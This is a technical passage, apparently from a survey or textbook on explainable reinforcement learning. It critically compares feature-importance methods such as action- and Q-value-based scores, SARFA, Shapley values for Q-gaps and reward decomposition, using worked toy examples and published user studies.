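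The answers depend on whether the graph is right, though. In another experiment, a car has to reach an endpoint quickly and stop there. Its controller accelerates until the remaining distance D falls to a critical value, then brakes. The state also includes the distance X from the start. Holding the other features fixed gives X an importance of zero, because the controller only uses D. Wang and colleagues draw an arrow from X to D, which gives X the same peak importance as D, 0.502. They argue that the distance travelled physically causes the distance left. But X and D always add up to the same total, so the data would fit an arrow from D to X equally well, and X would then score zero. Whether X matters depends on whether we want to know which features the controller uses or what caused their values.

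Causal scores, which include a feature's indirect effects, don't always differ much from ordinary saliency scores. Wang and colleagues report that humidity matters more in the irrigation problem once its effect on crop weight is counted. We can calculate the size of that effect in the state they analyse from the policy and crop formulas in their appendix. One unit of humidity changes irrigation by about 0.60 directly, and the effect through crop weight adds or subtracts at most 0.03, if the irrigation value in the growth formula lies between 0 and 1. In Lunar Lander, their most complex test, the two kinds of score differed only for position and angle, the features that also affect whether the lander's legs touch the ground.

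A score computed from a causal model isn't necessarily relevant to the agent's choices or values. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains a model to predict the next state s′ from the state and action, and defines the importance of a feature s_i as the average of |∂s′/∂s_i|. The highest-scoring features were sensible, such as the pole's angle in a pole-balancing task. The scores also varied 82% less between nearby states than random scores did, though random scores are an easy baseline to beat on stability. The formula includes neither the policy nor the Q-values, so it measures how a feature affects the next state, and a feature could score highly even if the agent ignored it.

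### Two scores for one change

Let s′ and a′ be the state and action that come out of the causal model after feature i has changed by δ. Wang and colleagues define two scores. Action-based importance is the change in the action per unit of change in the feature:

$$w_i = \frac{|a' - a|}{|\delta|}$$

Q-value-based importance is the change in the Q-value:

$$w_i^Q = \frac{|Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)|}{|\delta|}$$

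In their experiments they compute each score for +δ and for −δ and take the average.

The Q-value-based score is meant to address a problem with the action-based score, which often fails when the agent has only a few actions. A small change in a feature usually leaves such an agent's action unchanged, so the feature scores zero, just like a feature with no influence on the action at all. A Q-value can shift by any amount, so the Q-value-based score can reflect changes too small to alter the action.

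Wang and colleagues compare the two scores on Blackjack, where the player tries to get closer to 21 than the dealer without going over. The state consists of the player's hand total, whether the player has an ace that can count as 11, and the dealer's visible card. The player either draws a card or sticks. The researchers trained an agent, fitted small neural networks to 50,000 recorded games to learn the causal equations, and computed both scores at each step of one game. They perturbed the hand total and the dealer's card by one point, and switched the ace between present and absent.

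The action-based scores came in bursts, and the hand's importance was zero at most steps because one point more or less didn't change the decision. Wang and colleagues consider the Q-value-based scores more reasonable here, since a player's hand is obviously crucial. Their judgment concerns a single game, and it isn't clear that their reason for it is the right one. A player who sticks on 20 would also stick on 19 but would win less often, so the hand matters to the Q-value whether or not it affects the choice.

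Wang and colleagues seem to show the same confusion when they explain one of their results. All features had their highest Q-value-based importance at the first step, which they attribute to that state being closest to the policy's decision boundary, the line between hands on which it draws and hands on which it sticks. Being close to the boundary would explain a high action-based score well. But a greedy agent's two actions have nearly equal Q-values there, so switching from one to the other barely changes the Q-value. Something else about that state probably made its Q-value sensitive to changes in the features.

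Both scores depend on δ. In the three-feature example, the action-based importance of S1 is 6.7 when δ is 0.1 and 9.9 when δ is 0.5, because the effect through S2 is curved. The dependence is worse with only two actions. The numerator is either zero or a fixed amount, so a larger δ gives more states a nonzero score but makes each of those scores smaller. Wang and colleagues see this in the car experiment. They warn against comparing scores computed with different values of δ and recommend making δ as small as practical. For the action-based score, however, a very small δ may never change the action. They also suggest dividing all scores by the highest one across features and time steps. This makes the peaks comparable, but the number of states with a score of zero still depends on δ.

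### Both scores on the two-feature example

In the two-feature example, neither feature affects the other and there is no noise, so changing one feature can only affect the action and the reward. The starting state is S1 = 0.5 and S2 = 0.4, where the agent takes action +1 and the Q-value is 40.5. The value of δ is 0.1.

Raising S1 to 0.6 leaves the action at +1 and raises the Q-value to 40.6, so the action-based importance is 0 and the Q-value-based importance is 0.1/0.1 = 1. Raising S2 to 0.5 also leaves the action at +1 but raises the Q-value to 50.5, so the action-based importance is again 0 and the Q-value-based importance is 10/0.1 = 100. Lowering the features by 0.1 gives the same scores.

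The action changes only when S1 crosses zero. If S1 is 0.05 and we lower it by 0.1, the agent switches from +1 to −1, and the action-based importance is 2/0.1 = 20.

| S1 before the change | Perturbation | Action-based: S1 | Action-based: S2 | Q-value-based: S1 | Q-value-based: S2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +0.1 or −0.1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 100 |
| 0.05 | +0.1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 100 |
| 0.05 | −0.1 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

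Wang and colleagues use this example to show that the Q-value-based score can pick the wrong feature. It rates S2 a hundred times as important as S1, although the policy depends only on S1. They state that the action-based score correctly identifies S1 as more important, but with δ = 0.1 it does so only when S1 is within 0.1 of zero. If S1 is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1, that happens in 10% of states. In the other 90%, both features score zero and the method can't rank them.

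The claim does hold on average. Over all states, the mean action-based importance is 1 for S1 and 0 for S2. These means are the same for any δ up to 1, because a larger δ crosses the boundary more often but the score is divided by a larger number. So the action-based score can show which features a policy uses in general, but it is much less useful for explaining a single decision, which is the purpose Wang and colleagues designed it for.

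In the last row of the table, lowering S1 from 0.05 to −0.05 reverses the agent's decision, yet the Q-value-based importance of S1 is exactly zero because the agent loses no reward when it switches actions.

### Why the Q-value-based score measures V(s)

This isn't an accident of the numbers. Suppose the policy π is deterministic and the learned equation for the action reproduces it exactly. Then a is π(s) and a′ is π(s′). The Q-value of the action that the policy itself chooses is by definition the state value, so

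$$w_i^Q = \frac{|Q(s',\pi(s')) - Q(s,\pi(s))|}{|\delta|} = \frac{|V(s') - V(s)|}{|\delta|}$$

Under these conditions, Q-value-based importance is the sensitivity of V(s) to the feature. Greydanus and colleagues measure nearly the same thing with their value map, except that they square the difference, don't divide by δ, and don't let other features change in response. In the two-feature example, V(s) = 100·S2 + |S1|, and the scores of 100 and 1 are the slopes of that function. When S1 goes from 0.05 to −0.05, |S1| doesn't change, so the score for S1 is zero.

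The identity fails if the policy is random, because V(s) averages over the actions while the formula uses the one action that the recovered noise produces. It also fails if the learned equation predicts an action that the policy wouldn't take. An explanation of a choice needs the Q-value of some alternative in the same state, and neither exception provides it. Q(s′,a′) and Q(s,a) may involve different actions, but each action is evaluated in a different state. The measure by Iyer and colleagues keeps the action fixed, so it can't be reduced to V(s) in this way, but it doesn't compare the chosen action with another one either. For the change from 0.05 to −0.05, it would record the drop in Q(+1) from 40.05 to 39.95 but not the rise in Q(−1) from 39.95 to 40.05, which makes −1 the better action.

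A feature can affect the Q-value without affecting the decision. Wang and colleagues give the example of crop pests, which reduce the harvest however much the agent irrigates and so lower every action's Q-value without changing which is highest. They therefore recommend the action-based score by default and the Q-value-based score as a supplement. In *Explain Your Move*, Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019) raise the same problem with the two saliency methods, using the example of a chess queen that affects the value of the position but plays no part in the move.

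That is sensible advice about which score to trust more, but the Q-value-based score doesn't solve the problem it was introduced to solve. When a feature has an action-based importance of zero, we want to know whether it is irrelevant to the choice or whether the perturbation was just too small to change the action. At S1 = 0.5, S2 is irrelevant to the choice, while S1 is relevant but its perturbation was too small. The Q-value-based score is 100 for S2 and 1 for S1, so anyone who used the higher score to identify the relevant feature would wrongly choose S2.

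## Which features account for the difference between two actions

In the two-feature example, Q-value-based importance ranks S2 above S1 because it measures a feature's effect on one Q-value at a time. The natural remedy is to measure the feature's effect on the Q-gap between two actions, which in the example depends only on S1. Puri and colleagues built a saliency method on roughly this idea, and *Explaining Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) combined it with Shapley values.

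### The argument for explaining the gap

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

- Someone who asks why an agent took action a and not action b wants to know what separates the two.
- A greedy agent's choice between a and b depends only on the sign of Q(s,a) − Q(s,b).
- So a feature that raises both Q-values by the same amount can't explain the choice.

This argument only covers questions about why an agent chose one action over another. If a car's value estimate suddenly drops, its owner may want to know why, and a feature like S2 is then the right answer even though it affects every action equally.

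By definition, a greedy agent choosing between two actions takes the one with the higher Q-value, so the sign of the gap between their Q-values determines its choice. With more than two actions, the chosen action must have a higher Q-value than every alternative, so there are several gaps to explain. A softmax agent's choice probabilities also depend on the size of the gaps, but a feature that shifts all Q-values equally still has no effect. The sign of the gap does not determine what an actor-critic agent does, because the actor may take the action that the critic rates lower.

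Attribution shows how much each feature contributes to the gap between two actions' Q-values. This is useful, but it isn't quite the same as explaining why the agent chose one action over the other. Suppose action a's Q-value is 100 higher than action b's, with one feature contributing 60 of the difference and another contributing 40. Removing either contribution would still leave a with the higher Q-value, so neither feature was necessary for the choice.

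The conclusion follows from simple arithmetic, but it applies only to one state and one change. Suppose the gap is S1 + S2·S3 and S3 is zero. Changing S2 then has no effect on the gap, although it would in any state where S3 isn't zero. Shapley values reveal S2's influence in some of these cases, because their calculation also includes situations in which S3 is unknown.

The same analysis works for continuous actions. In the original two-feature example, the action can be any number from −1 to 1, so there is no single alternative to compare it with. The slope of the Q-value with respect to the action therefore replaces the gap between two actions' Q-values. This slope equals S1 in every state and doesn't depend on S2.

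Huber, Limmer and colleagues (2022) point out in *Benchmarking perturbation-based saliency maps for explaining Atari agents* that each output of a value-based network encodes both the value of the current state and what the agent can expect from the action. A saliency map for one output therefore mixes the two.

### Which alternative?

The features that explain why the racing car prefers left depend on which alternative left is compared with. Suppose the car's Q-values are 5 for left, 4 for right and 0 for straight on. If the goal weren't on the left, the Q-value of left would be 1. If there were no obstacle ahead, the Q-value of straight on would be 8. Neither change affects the other two Q-values.

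| Left compared with | Q-gap | Without the goal | Without the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right (second best) | 1 | −3 | 1 |
| Straight on (worst) | 5 | 1 | −3 |
| Average of the two | 3 | −1 | −1 |

The goal and the obstacle rank differently depending on what the action is compared with, and each ranking is correct for its own comparison. When the comparison is with right, the goal changes the gap by 4 points and the obstacle doesn't change it. When it is with straight on, the obstacle changes the gap by 8 points and the goal by 4. When it is with the average, each changes the gap by 4 points.

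The second-best action is a sensible default for comparison because its Q-value is closest to that of the chosen action. But in the cliff state, where the Q-values are 10, 9.9 and −50, this comparison leaves a gap of only 0.1 to explain and doesn't show that the agent avoided the action valued at −50. Comparing with the worst action gives a large gap, but nobody may have expected the agent to take that action. An average gives every action the same weight, so adding a few absurd actions changes the explanation even if they had no effect on the choice.

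The best action to compare against is often the one the user had in mind. Saulières describes several methods that let the user supply the alternative. One of them, from *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning in terms of Expected Consequences*, modifies the agent's Q-values so that its policy follows the user's suggestion around the state being explained. Attributing the Q-gap to features doesn't require this modification when the alternative is a single action, as long as the agent has a reasonable Q-value for that action.

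### SARFA

SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), a method by Puri and colleagues, removes one feature at a time to test whether it is specific and relevant. A feature is specific if removing it lowers the Q-value of the chosen action more than those of the other actions. It is relevant if removing it leaves the other actions' Q-values much the same relative to one another.

Let â be the chosen action and s′ the state without the feature. SARFA first turns the Q-values into shares with a softmax:

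$$P(s,\hat a) = \frac{e^{Q(s,\hat a)}}{\sum_b e^{Q(s,b)}}, \qquad \Delta p = P(s,\hat a) - P(s',\hat a)$$

Δp measures specificity. If the feature affects all Q-values equally, Δp is zero.

For relevance, SARFA leaves out the chosen action and computes a second softmax, P_rem, over the remaining ones. It then compares the results with and without the feature by means of the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ:

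$$D_{KL} = \sum_{b \neq \hat a} P_{rem}(s',b) \log \frac{P_{rem}(s',b)}{P_{rem}(s,b)}, \qquad K = \frac{1}{1 + D_{KL}}$$

K is 1 when the other actions keep their relative standing and approaches 0 as they change more. The saliency of the feature is the harmonic mean of the two quantities, which is low if either of them is low:

$$S = \frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K + \Delta p}$$

In the two-feature example with S1 = 0.5, the agent takes +1 and P is 0.731. Setting S1 to 0 makes the two Q-values equal, so P falls to 0.5 and Δp is 0.231. There is only one action besides the chosen one, so P_rem is always 1, D_KL is always 0 and K is always 1. The saliency of S1 is 2 × 0.231 / 1.231 = 0.375. Setting S2 to 0 lowers both Q-values by 40 and leaves P at 0.731, so the saliency of S2 is 0. SARFA identifies the right feature in this state, while the action-based score of Wang and colleagues is zero for both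 features.

The formula does not properly handle features that count against the chosen action. Removing such a feature raises P and makes Δp negative, and the harmonic mean then no longer behaves like an average. With K = 1 and Δp = −0.231, the result is −0.60, outside the 0-to-1 range that Puri and colleagues specify for saliency. A change in the Q-gap can handle these features, because a negative value means that the feature favoured the alternative.

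The relevance term has a more basic problem when there are more than two actions. Puri and colleagues discuss a chess position in which the engine moves a bishop to b6. Removing a black pawn on c6 would make another move, bishop to b4, more attractive without changing the value of the move played. They conclude that the pawn isn't relevant to the move and should get a low score. But someone who asks why the engine didn't play bishop to b4 needs to know about the pawn.

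The effect can be large. In the racing car example, removing either the goal or the obstacle reduces P for left from 73% to 5% and changes the greedy agent's choice. The goal affects only the chosen action, so its K is 1 and its saliency is 0.81. The obstacle matters because it makes going straight on worse, but this also changes the relative standing of the other two actions, so its K is only 0.21 and SARFA gives it a saliency of only 0.32.

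The relevance term still helps identify the features the chosen action depends on, which in chess means the pieces that take part in a tactic, but it is much less suited to explaining why the agent rejected a particular alternative.

### Testing SARFA on chess players

Puri and colleagues gave 15 chess puzzles to 40 players rated between 1600 and 2000. For each puzzle, the players saw either no saliency map or a map made by one of three methods: that of Greydanus and colleagues, that of Iyer and colleagues, or SARFA.

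| | No map | SARFA | Greydanus and colleagues | Iyer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles solved | 56.67% | 72.41% | 40.84% | 24.60% |
| Average time (seconds) | 77.53 | 67.02 | 70.95 | 102.26 |

According to these figures, SARFA's maps helped players, while the older maps hindered them on balance. Puri and colleagues report that maps made with Greydanus and colleagues' method often confused players by highlighting unrelated pieces. That fits the argument for explaining the gap, since a piece can affect the value of a position without affecting which move is best.

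However, the paper's text doesn't match its table. The text describes the maps from Iyer and colleagues' method as marginally better than no map, but in the table, players who saw these maps solved fewer than half as many puzzles as players who saw none, and took 25 seconds longer. According to the introduction, SARFA improves accuracy by nearly 25% and cuts solving time by 31% compared with existing approaches. In the table, SARFA beats the better of the older methods by 32 percentage points in accuracy but only about 6% in time. At least some of these numbers must be wrong, and the paper reports no significance tests.

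The study also may not have measured understanding. Each map explains the engine's move, which is normally the solution to the chess puzzle. A map that highlights the few pieces involved is therefore a good hint, and people can use it without learning anything about how the engine chose the move.

A second test used 100 puzzles with a single correct move each. Three experts rated above 2200 marked the pieces that mattered for each move, and a majority vote settled disagreements. SARFA matched the experts' choices better than both older methods. Its AUC was 0.92, which means that a randomly chosen important piece scored higher than a randomly chosen unimportant one 92% of the time. The AUC stayed at 0.92 after Puri and colleagues removed a random unimportant piece from each position. The harmonic mean of Δp and K also worked better than either one alone, or than their average, geometric mean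 or minimum.

This is better evidence than the study with players, but it shows only that SARFA's results match strong human players' judgments about what matters in a position. An engine could reach the same move for other reasons. Most of the chess results also come from Stockfish, which isn't a reinforcement-learning agent. The version tested searches through possible moves and evaluates positions with hand-made rules. The Atari examples use the A3C agents of Greydanus and colleagues, which have no Q-values, and the paper doesn't explain what replaced Q-values in the formula.

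Huber and colleagues, whose results Saulières summarises, tested how faithfully saliency maps from five perturbation methods reflect the decisions of Atari agents. In one test, they started from a heavily distorted image and restored the most salient pixels first. If a map ranks the important pixels highest, the agent should soon choose its original action again. SARFA was one of the two best methods in this test. In another test, they replaced the network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer, which should change a map considerably. The maps from all five methods depended on the weights, but those from the method of Greydanus and colleagues did so only slightly.

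SARFA can't show the importance of an empty square, because it only removes pieces. It also considers each feature separately, so it can miss features that substitute for one another. VisionMask, from *Why the Agent Made that Decision* (2024), instead trains a second network to produce a separate map for each candidate action. Users can compare the maps for a and b, but the scores range from 0 to 1 and aren't in units of reward, so subtracting one map from the other wouldn't divide the Q-gap among the features.

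### Shapley values for the gap

Shi and colleagues do divide up the gap. Their method, Counterfactual Shapley Values, treats the state features as players and defines the payoff of a group C as the gap between the best action a* and an alternative b when only the features in C are available:

$$v(C) = Q^C(s^C, a^*) - Q^C(s^C, b)$$

Here s^C is the part of the state that C covers. A second version averages the gap over the alternatives. Its equation includes a*, whose gap is zero, but the published results average over only the other actions. This scales every feature's score up by the same factor, so the ranking doesn't change.

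Because Shapley values are linear, each feature's share of this gap is its share of one Q-value minus its share of the other. Someone who has computed the attributions for every action can therefore explain any pair by subtracting one action's attributions from the other's. For the averaged version, they subtract the mean of the other actions' attributions.

Suppose the two features in the running example are independent and each has a mean of zero, so the expected contribution of an unknown feature to the Q-value is also zero. S2 then gets an attribution of 40 for both actions, while S1 gets 0.5 for action +1 and −0.5 for action −1. Subtracting the attributions for action −1 from those for action +1 gives S2 a share of 0 and S1 a share of 1.0, which is the whole gap. If the features were correlated, the conditional approach would also give S2 some credit.

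To find Q^C, Shi and colleagues train a new agent for every subset of features, which means 15 agents for four features and over a thousand for ten. An agent trained without a feature may learn a different strategy to compensate, so the scores describe how useful the features are for learning the task rather than directly describing how the original agent uses them.

The first experiment used a small grid in which the best move from every cell is to the right. Since moving right changes only the column, the column should get most of the credit. An ordinary Shapley attribution of the state value gives the row more credit than the column in one cell, 5.5 against 3.5. The averaged contrast gives the column most of the credit in every cell, with values between 2.1 and 3.7 for the column and between −0.8 and 0.4 for the row.

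These figures, however, come from a variant that compares the state values of the two cells where the agent would land, not from the Q-gap, so they credit the row and column of the landing cells rather than those of the cell where the agent decides. The published contrasts match simple subtraction to within rounding, but one of the attributions being subtracted seems to be wrong. Moving right from (2,0) leads to (2,1), whose value splits into 5.5 and 5.5 elsewhere in the same table, but the entry for this move is 4.3 and 6.8, which belongs to the cell above. Compared with staying put, the row therefore gets −1.2 when it should get 0. Shi and colleagues explain this odd result by the agent's different paths through the grid.

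In FrozenLake, the agent has to cross a grid of ice without falling into a hole. Shi and colleagues explain why it should move south rather than north from a cell where moving north would leave it in place. They give the cell's first coordinate an importance of 0.12 and its second 0.93. The vertical coordinate should get most of the credit for a move south, so these scores make sense if that coordinate is second, as in the caption's [2,0], but are puzzling if it is first, as in the table's (0,2).

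The Taxi task is the most complex of the three. Its state consists of the taxi's row and column, the passenger's location and the destination. In one state, the taxi is at the destination with the passenger on board and should drop them off. In another, the taxi is at the passenger's location and should pick them up.

| Best action | Row | Column | Passenger | Destination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop off | −1.3 | −0.4 | −0.02 | 0.2 |
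| Pick up | −0.9 | −0.4 | 0.16 | −0.0 |

The scores in the table can't be right, although they seem to explain both decisions well. The only positive score goes to the destination when the taxi should drop the passenger off, and to the passenger's location when it should pick them up. But Shi and colleagues set the payoff of the empty group to zero, so the Shapley shares must sum to the gap, and the gap between the best action and any other can't be negative. The scores in the table sum to −1.52 and −1.14, and in the drop-off state one comparison with a single alternative sums to −5.9.

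The positive totals are also implausible. Dropping the passenger off earns 20 points. A failed pick-up loses 10 points and delays those 20, so the gap between the two actions must be at least 10, but the reported shares for this comparison sum to only 0.5. The separately trained agents may have had inaccurate Q-values. Whatever the cause, these results provide little evidence about how well the method works, and the argument for attributing the gap rests on the mathematics instead.

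### Advantage instead of a chosen alternative

A saliency method by Yan (2023), which Saulières also describes, blurs parts of the image as Greydanus and colleagues do, but measures the effect on the advantage, Q(s,a) − V(s). A feature that raises every Q-value equally raises V(s) by the same amount, so it doesn't change the advantage. The advantage compares an action with what the policy does on average, so the user doesn't have to choose an alternative action.

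That convenience has a drawback when the policy is greedy. V(s) is then the Q-value of the chosen action, so that action's advantage is zero, and blurring a feature changes it only if another action becomes better. In the two-feature example, setting S1 to 0 makes the two actions equal, so the advantage of action +1 is zero before and after, and S1 gets no credit. Action-based importance has the same weakness, since it also gives zero to any feature whose removal doesn't change the decision.

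With a softmax policy at τ = 1, the state value is 40.23 and the advantage of +1 is 0.27. Setting S1 to 0 reduces this advantage to 0, while setting S2 to 0 leaves it unchanged. The measure therefore works here, but its size depends on both the Q-values and how random the policy is. Explaining the advantage of a rejected action would avoid the problem with greedy policies, and would amount to explaining a Q-gap.

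A dueling network computes the state value and the advantages in separate streams. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes gradient-based saliency maps for such a network in a driving game. The advantage stream responded to nearby cars in critical situations and to nothing in particular when the road was clear. A map that explains a choice should show this pattern, because the choice of action hardly matters on an empty road.

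### Changing the rewards without changing the behaviour

The strongest case against explaining a choice by a single Q-value comes from reward shaping, which designers use to help agents learn faster. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied a form of shaping that leaves the optimal policy unchanged. The designer assigns a number Φ(s), the potential, to every state. Whenever the agent moves from s to s′, it receives an extra reward of

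$$F = \gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Over an episode that runs from state s₀ to state s_T, the extra rewards form a sum in which almost everything cancels:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \big(\gamma \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the final state has a potential of zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains. This holds whatever the agent does along the way, so for any fixed policy the new Q-values are

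$$Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \Phi(s)$$

Shaping subtracts the same number from every action's Q-value in a state, so all Q-gaps, advantages and the greedy action stay the same.

In the two-feature example, let the potential Φ be 100·S2 during the episode and zero once it ends. The extra reward is then −100·S2, so the total reward becomes a·S1. The two Q-values fall from 40.5 and 39.5 to 0.5 and −0.5. The agent makes the same choice in every state, but the Q-value-based importance of S2 falls from 100 to 0.

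A designer can produce almost any other score in the same way. With Φ = −1,000·S2, the importance of S2 rises to 1,100. A potential of −50·S3 gives an importance of 50 to S3, a feature unrelated to the task. If Φ(s) is the original state value V(s), the new state value is zero everywhere, so every feature has an importance of zero under a deterministic policy.

The agents before and after shaping have different Q-values, so their scores for importance to the Q-value differ, and these scores correctly describe each agent's estimates. But the two agents behave identically, so the difference in scores can't be a difference in why they act as they do. The gaps between actions' Q-values are guaranteed to stay the same only if the Q-values are exact. Shaping can change what an agent learns in limited training, and then the gaps may change as well.

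Multiplying all rewards by 10 also doesn't change which actions a greedy agent chooses. In the example, the Q-gap and its attribution grow from 1 to 10, and S1 still accounts for all of the gap. SARFA's score also rises, but not in proportion to the rewards, because it uses a softmax. P for action +1 rises from 0.731 to almost 1, so setting S1 to 0 now lowers it by 0.5, and the saliency of S1 rises from 0.375 to 0.667.

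| Measure | Original (S1, S2) | Shaped with Φ = 100·S2 (S1, S2) | All rewards × 10 (S1, S2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-value-based importance | 1, 100 | 1, 0 | 10, 1,000 |
| Shapley value for Q(+1) | 0.5, 40 | 0.5, 0 | 5, 400 |
| SARFA | 0.375, 0 | 0.375, 0 | 0.667, 0 |
| Shapley value for the Q-gap | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 10, 0 |

With more actions and features, rescaling the Q-values can change SARFA's ranking of features as well as their scores, because it changes Δp and K by different amounts. The units therefore matter. For example, a chess engine's evaluations can be in pawns or in hundredths of a pawn, and using the second unit makes every difference in SARFA's input a hundred times larger.

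For a softmax agent, the natural choice is the agent's own temperature, which makes Δp the actual change in the probability of the action. A greedy agent has no temperature, so someone has to choose one. Dividing all Q-values by the difference between the highest and lowest in the original state would keep the saliency of S1 at 0.375 for any reward scale. However, a state where the wrong action loses a thousandth of a point could then score as high as one where it loses a thousand points.

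## Which expected consequences account for the difference

Attributing a Q-gap to state features shows which parts of the current state favour one action over another, but not what the agent expects to gain by choosing that action. We may learn that the racing car swerved because of the obstacle without knowing whether a crash penalty or lost time made the difference. Since a Q-value is an expected sum of future rewards, we can also divide a Q-gap among those rewards by what they are for, when they arrive or where the agent collects them.

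### A Q-value for each kind of reward

Designers often build a reward by adding up several parts, such as a bonus for landing safely and a cost for fuel. The agent normally receives only the total. Reward decomposition keeps the parts, or components, separate and estimates a Q-value for each:

$$R(s,a) = \sum_c R_c(s,a), \qquad Q(s,a) = \sum_c Q_c(s,a)$$

Q_c(s,a) is the expected discounted sum of rewards of type c when the agent takes action a and then follows its usual policy. In the two-feature example, the natural components are 100·S2 and a·S1. The first is the same for both actions, so the second accounts for the whole difference in Q-value.

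*Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Russell and Zimdars, 2003) gave each part of the reward to a separate agent. Later work used such splits mainly to speed up learning, until *Explaining Deep Adaptive Programs via Reward Decomposition* (Erwig, Fern and colleagues, 2018) used them for explanation. Its example was a game with points for each fruit and a penalty for lightning.

The difficult part is training the components so that they describe one and the same policy. Juozapaitis and colleagues do this in two steps. After each move, their algorithm adds up the components for every action in the next state s′ and finds the action with the highest total:

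$$a^+ = \arg\max_b \sum_c Q_c(s',b)$$

It then updates every component using that shared action:

$$Q_c(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q_c(s,a) + \alpha\,\big(r_c + \gamma\, Q_c(s',a^+)\big)$$

When the values are stored in a table, each component provably converges to its true value under the optimal policy, given the usual conditions for Q-learning. The proof doesn't cover the neural-network version.

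The Hybrid Reward Architecture (HRA), which van Seijen and colleagues published in 2017, instead computes each component's value using the action that is best for that component in the next state. Suppose going left from that state leads to gold worth 10, going right leads to treasure worth 15, and the agent can get only one of them. The gold component is 10 and the treasure component is 15. Their sum, 25, isn't the Q-value of any policy, because the best policy earns only 15.

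Juozapaitis and colleagues found this error in Cliffworld, a small grid with gold, treasure, cliffs and a monster. From the cell directly below the treasure, the HRA agent kept walking into a wall until the episode ended. Taking the treasure would have ended the episode, so that move got no credit for gold. Every other move got credit for both rewards, because the gold component was computed as if the agent would later go to the gold, and the treasure component as if it would later go to the treasure. The grid is small enough to compute the true component values. HRA's estimates stayed far from them, while the new method's estimates had almost no error.

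Russell and Zimdars trained their components with SARSA, an algorithm that updates Q-values using the action the agent takes next, including random exploratory moves. These components add up correctly, but they describe an agent that never stops exploring. After exploration ends, the agent's Q-values can still include penalties for mistakes it no longer makes.

### Reasons for and against an action

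The reward difference explanation, or RDX, compares two actions component by component:

$$\Delta_c(s,a,b) = Q_c(s,a) - Q_c(s,b)$$

A positive Δ_c is a reason for a, a negative one is a reason for b, and together they sum to the Q-gap. Suppose a racing car prefers left to right, with these differences:

| Component | Left minus right |
|---|---|
| Progress | +4 |
| Race position | +3 |
| Fuel | +1 |
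| Tyre wear | −5 |
| Damage | −1 |
| Q-gap | +2 |

Five numbers are easy to read, but Juozapaitis and colleagues mention that the reward for an agent playing the game Dota 2 has more than ten parts. They therefore define a minimal sufficient explanation, or MSX, which keeps only the most important reasons. It starts from the total disadvantage of the preferred action:

$$d = \sum_{c:\,\Delta_c < 0} |\Delta_c|$$

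Here d = 5 + 1 = 6. The positive set, MSX⁺, is the smallest set of positive reasons whose sum exceeds d. Progress alone does not exceed 6, but progress and race position add up to 7, so the set contains these two reasons and excludes fuel.

The negative set, MSX⁻, is meant to show why the positive set can't be any smaller. We add up MSX⁺ without its smallest member:

$$v = \sum_{c \in MSX^+} \Delta_c - \min_{c \in MSX^+} \Delta_c$$

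In the example, v = 7 − 3 = 4. MSX⁻ is the smallest set of negative reasons whose total size exceeds v, so it contains only tyre wear, at 5. The short explanation is that progress and race position together outweigh everything that counts against left, but tyre wear would outweigh either of them alone.

Juozapaitis and colleagues describe the reasons in MSX⁺ as necessary, but each is necessary only for the set to be sufficient. If fuel were also worth +3, progress and race position could still form MSX⁺, with tyre wear as MSX⁻. The Q-gap would then be 4, so the car would still prefer left without its advantage in race position. MSX⁺ therefore contains enough reasons to justify the preference, but the agent might still have that preference if any one of them were removed.

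The definition also has a small gap. Juozapaitis and colleagues write that both sets are empty when every reason is positive. But d is then 0, and the empty set's sum of 0 doesn't exceed it, so the formula, taken literally, selects the largest positive reason. This is easy to fix by treating the case separately.

These explanations were useful for finding faults. In Lunar Lander, Juozapaitis and colleagues split the reward into eight components, four of them shaping rewards. They expected the crash penalty to matter most when the lander was close to the pad and the agent had to choose between firing the main engine and doing nothing. But the minimal sufficient explanation (MSX) consisted of shaping rewards for speed and distance to the pad, and the same pattern appeared at most other decisions.

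Potential-based shaping, which Ng and colleagues proved leaves the optimal policy unchanged, shifts the Q-values of all actions in a state by the same amount, so its components in an RDX would be zero. If shaping dominates the difference between two actions, either the shaping isn't potential-based or the learned Q-values are wrong.

The HRA lander also had large positive Q-values for some penalties, although a penalty can never add reward. Juozapaitis and colleagues traced this to the optimiser, which produced small positive values early in training that later updates amplified. Someone looking only at the total Q-value would probably have missed the error.

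### Showing reward bars to non-experts

Those case studies show what the researchers themselves could learn from the components. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested whether the components help people without a background in AI. They recruited 124 people at Oregon State University and excluded computer science majors and anyone who had taken an AI course.

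The participants watched an agent play a simple strategy game in which it had to attack one of four objects at each of 14 decision points. The agent had six reward components, such as damage to enemy forts and damage to friendly forts. Participants first predicted the agent's choice, then saw what it did along with one of four displays:

- the game alone, for the control group
- saliency maps
- reward bars, which showed the Q-value of each component for each action
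- both the maps and the bars.

At the end, the participants described in their own words how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions against a list of concepts.

People who saw both explanations scored significantly higher than the control group (p = 0.005). Neither explanation alone led to a significant improvement. When Anderson and colleagues pooled the groups, people with reward bars scored higher than people without them (p = 0.012), and the effect of the saliency maps was weaker (p = 0.086). The researchers randomised whole sessions rather than individuals, so these p-values may be somewhat too low.

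The agent's Q-values included large penalties for damaging friendly forts, even for attacks on enemies and even though the trained agent never attacked a friendly fort when it had another option. Eight participants noticed this flaw, and all eight had seen the reward bars. The flaw arose because SARSA had learned the value of a policy that sometimes attacked friends at random. The bars correctly showed the estimates that the agent used to choose, but those estimates were too pessimistic about its own future behaviour.

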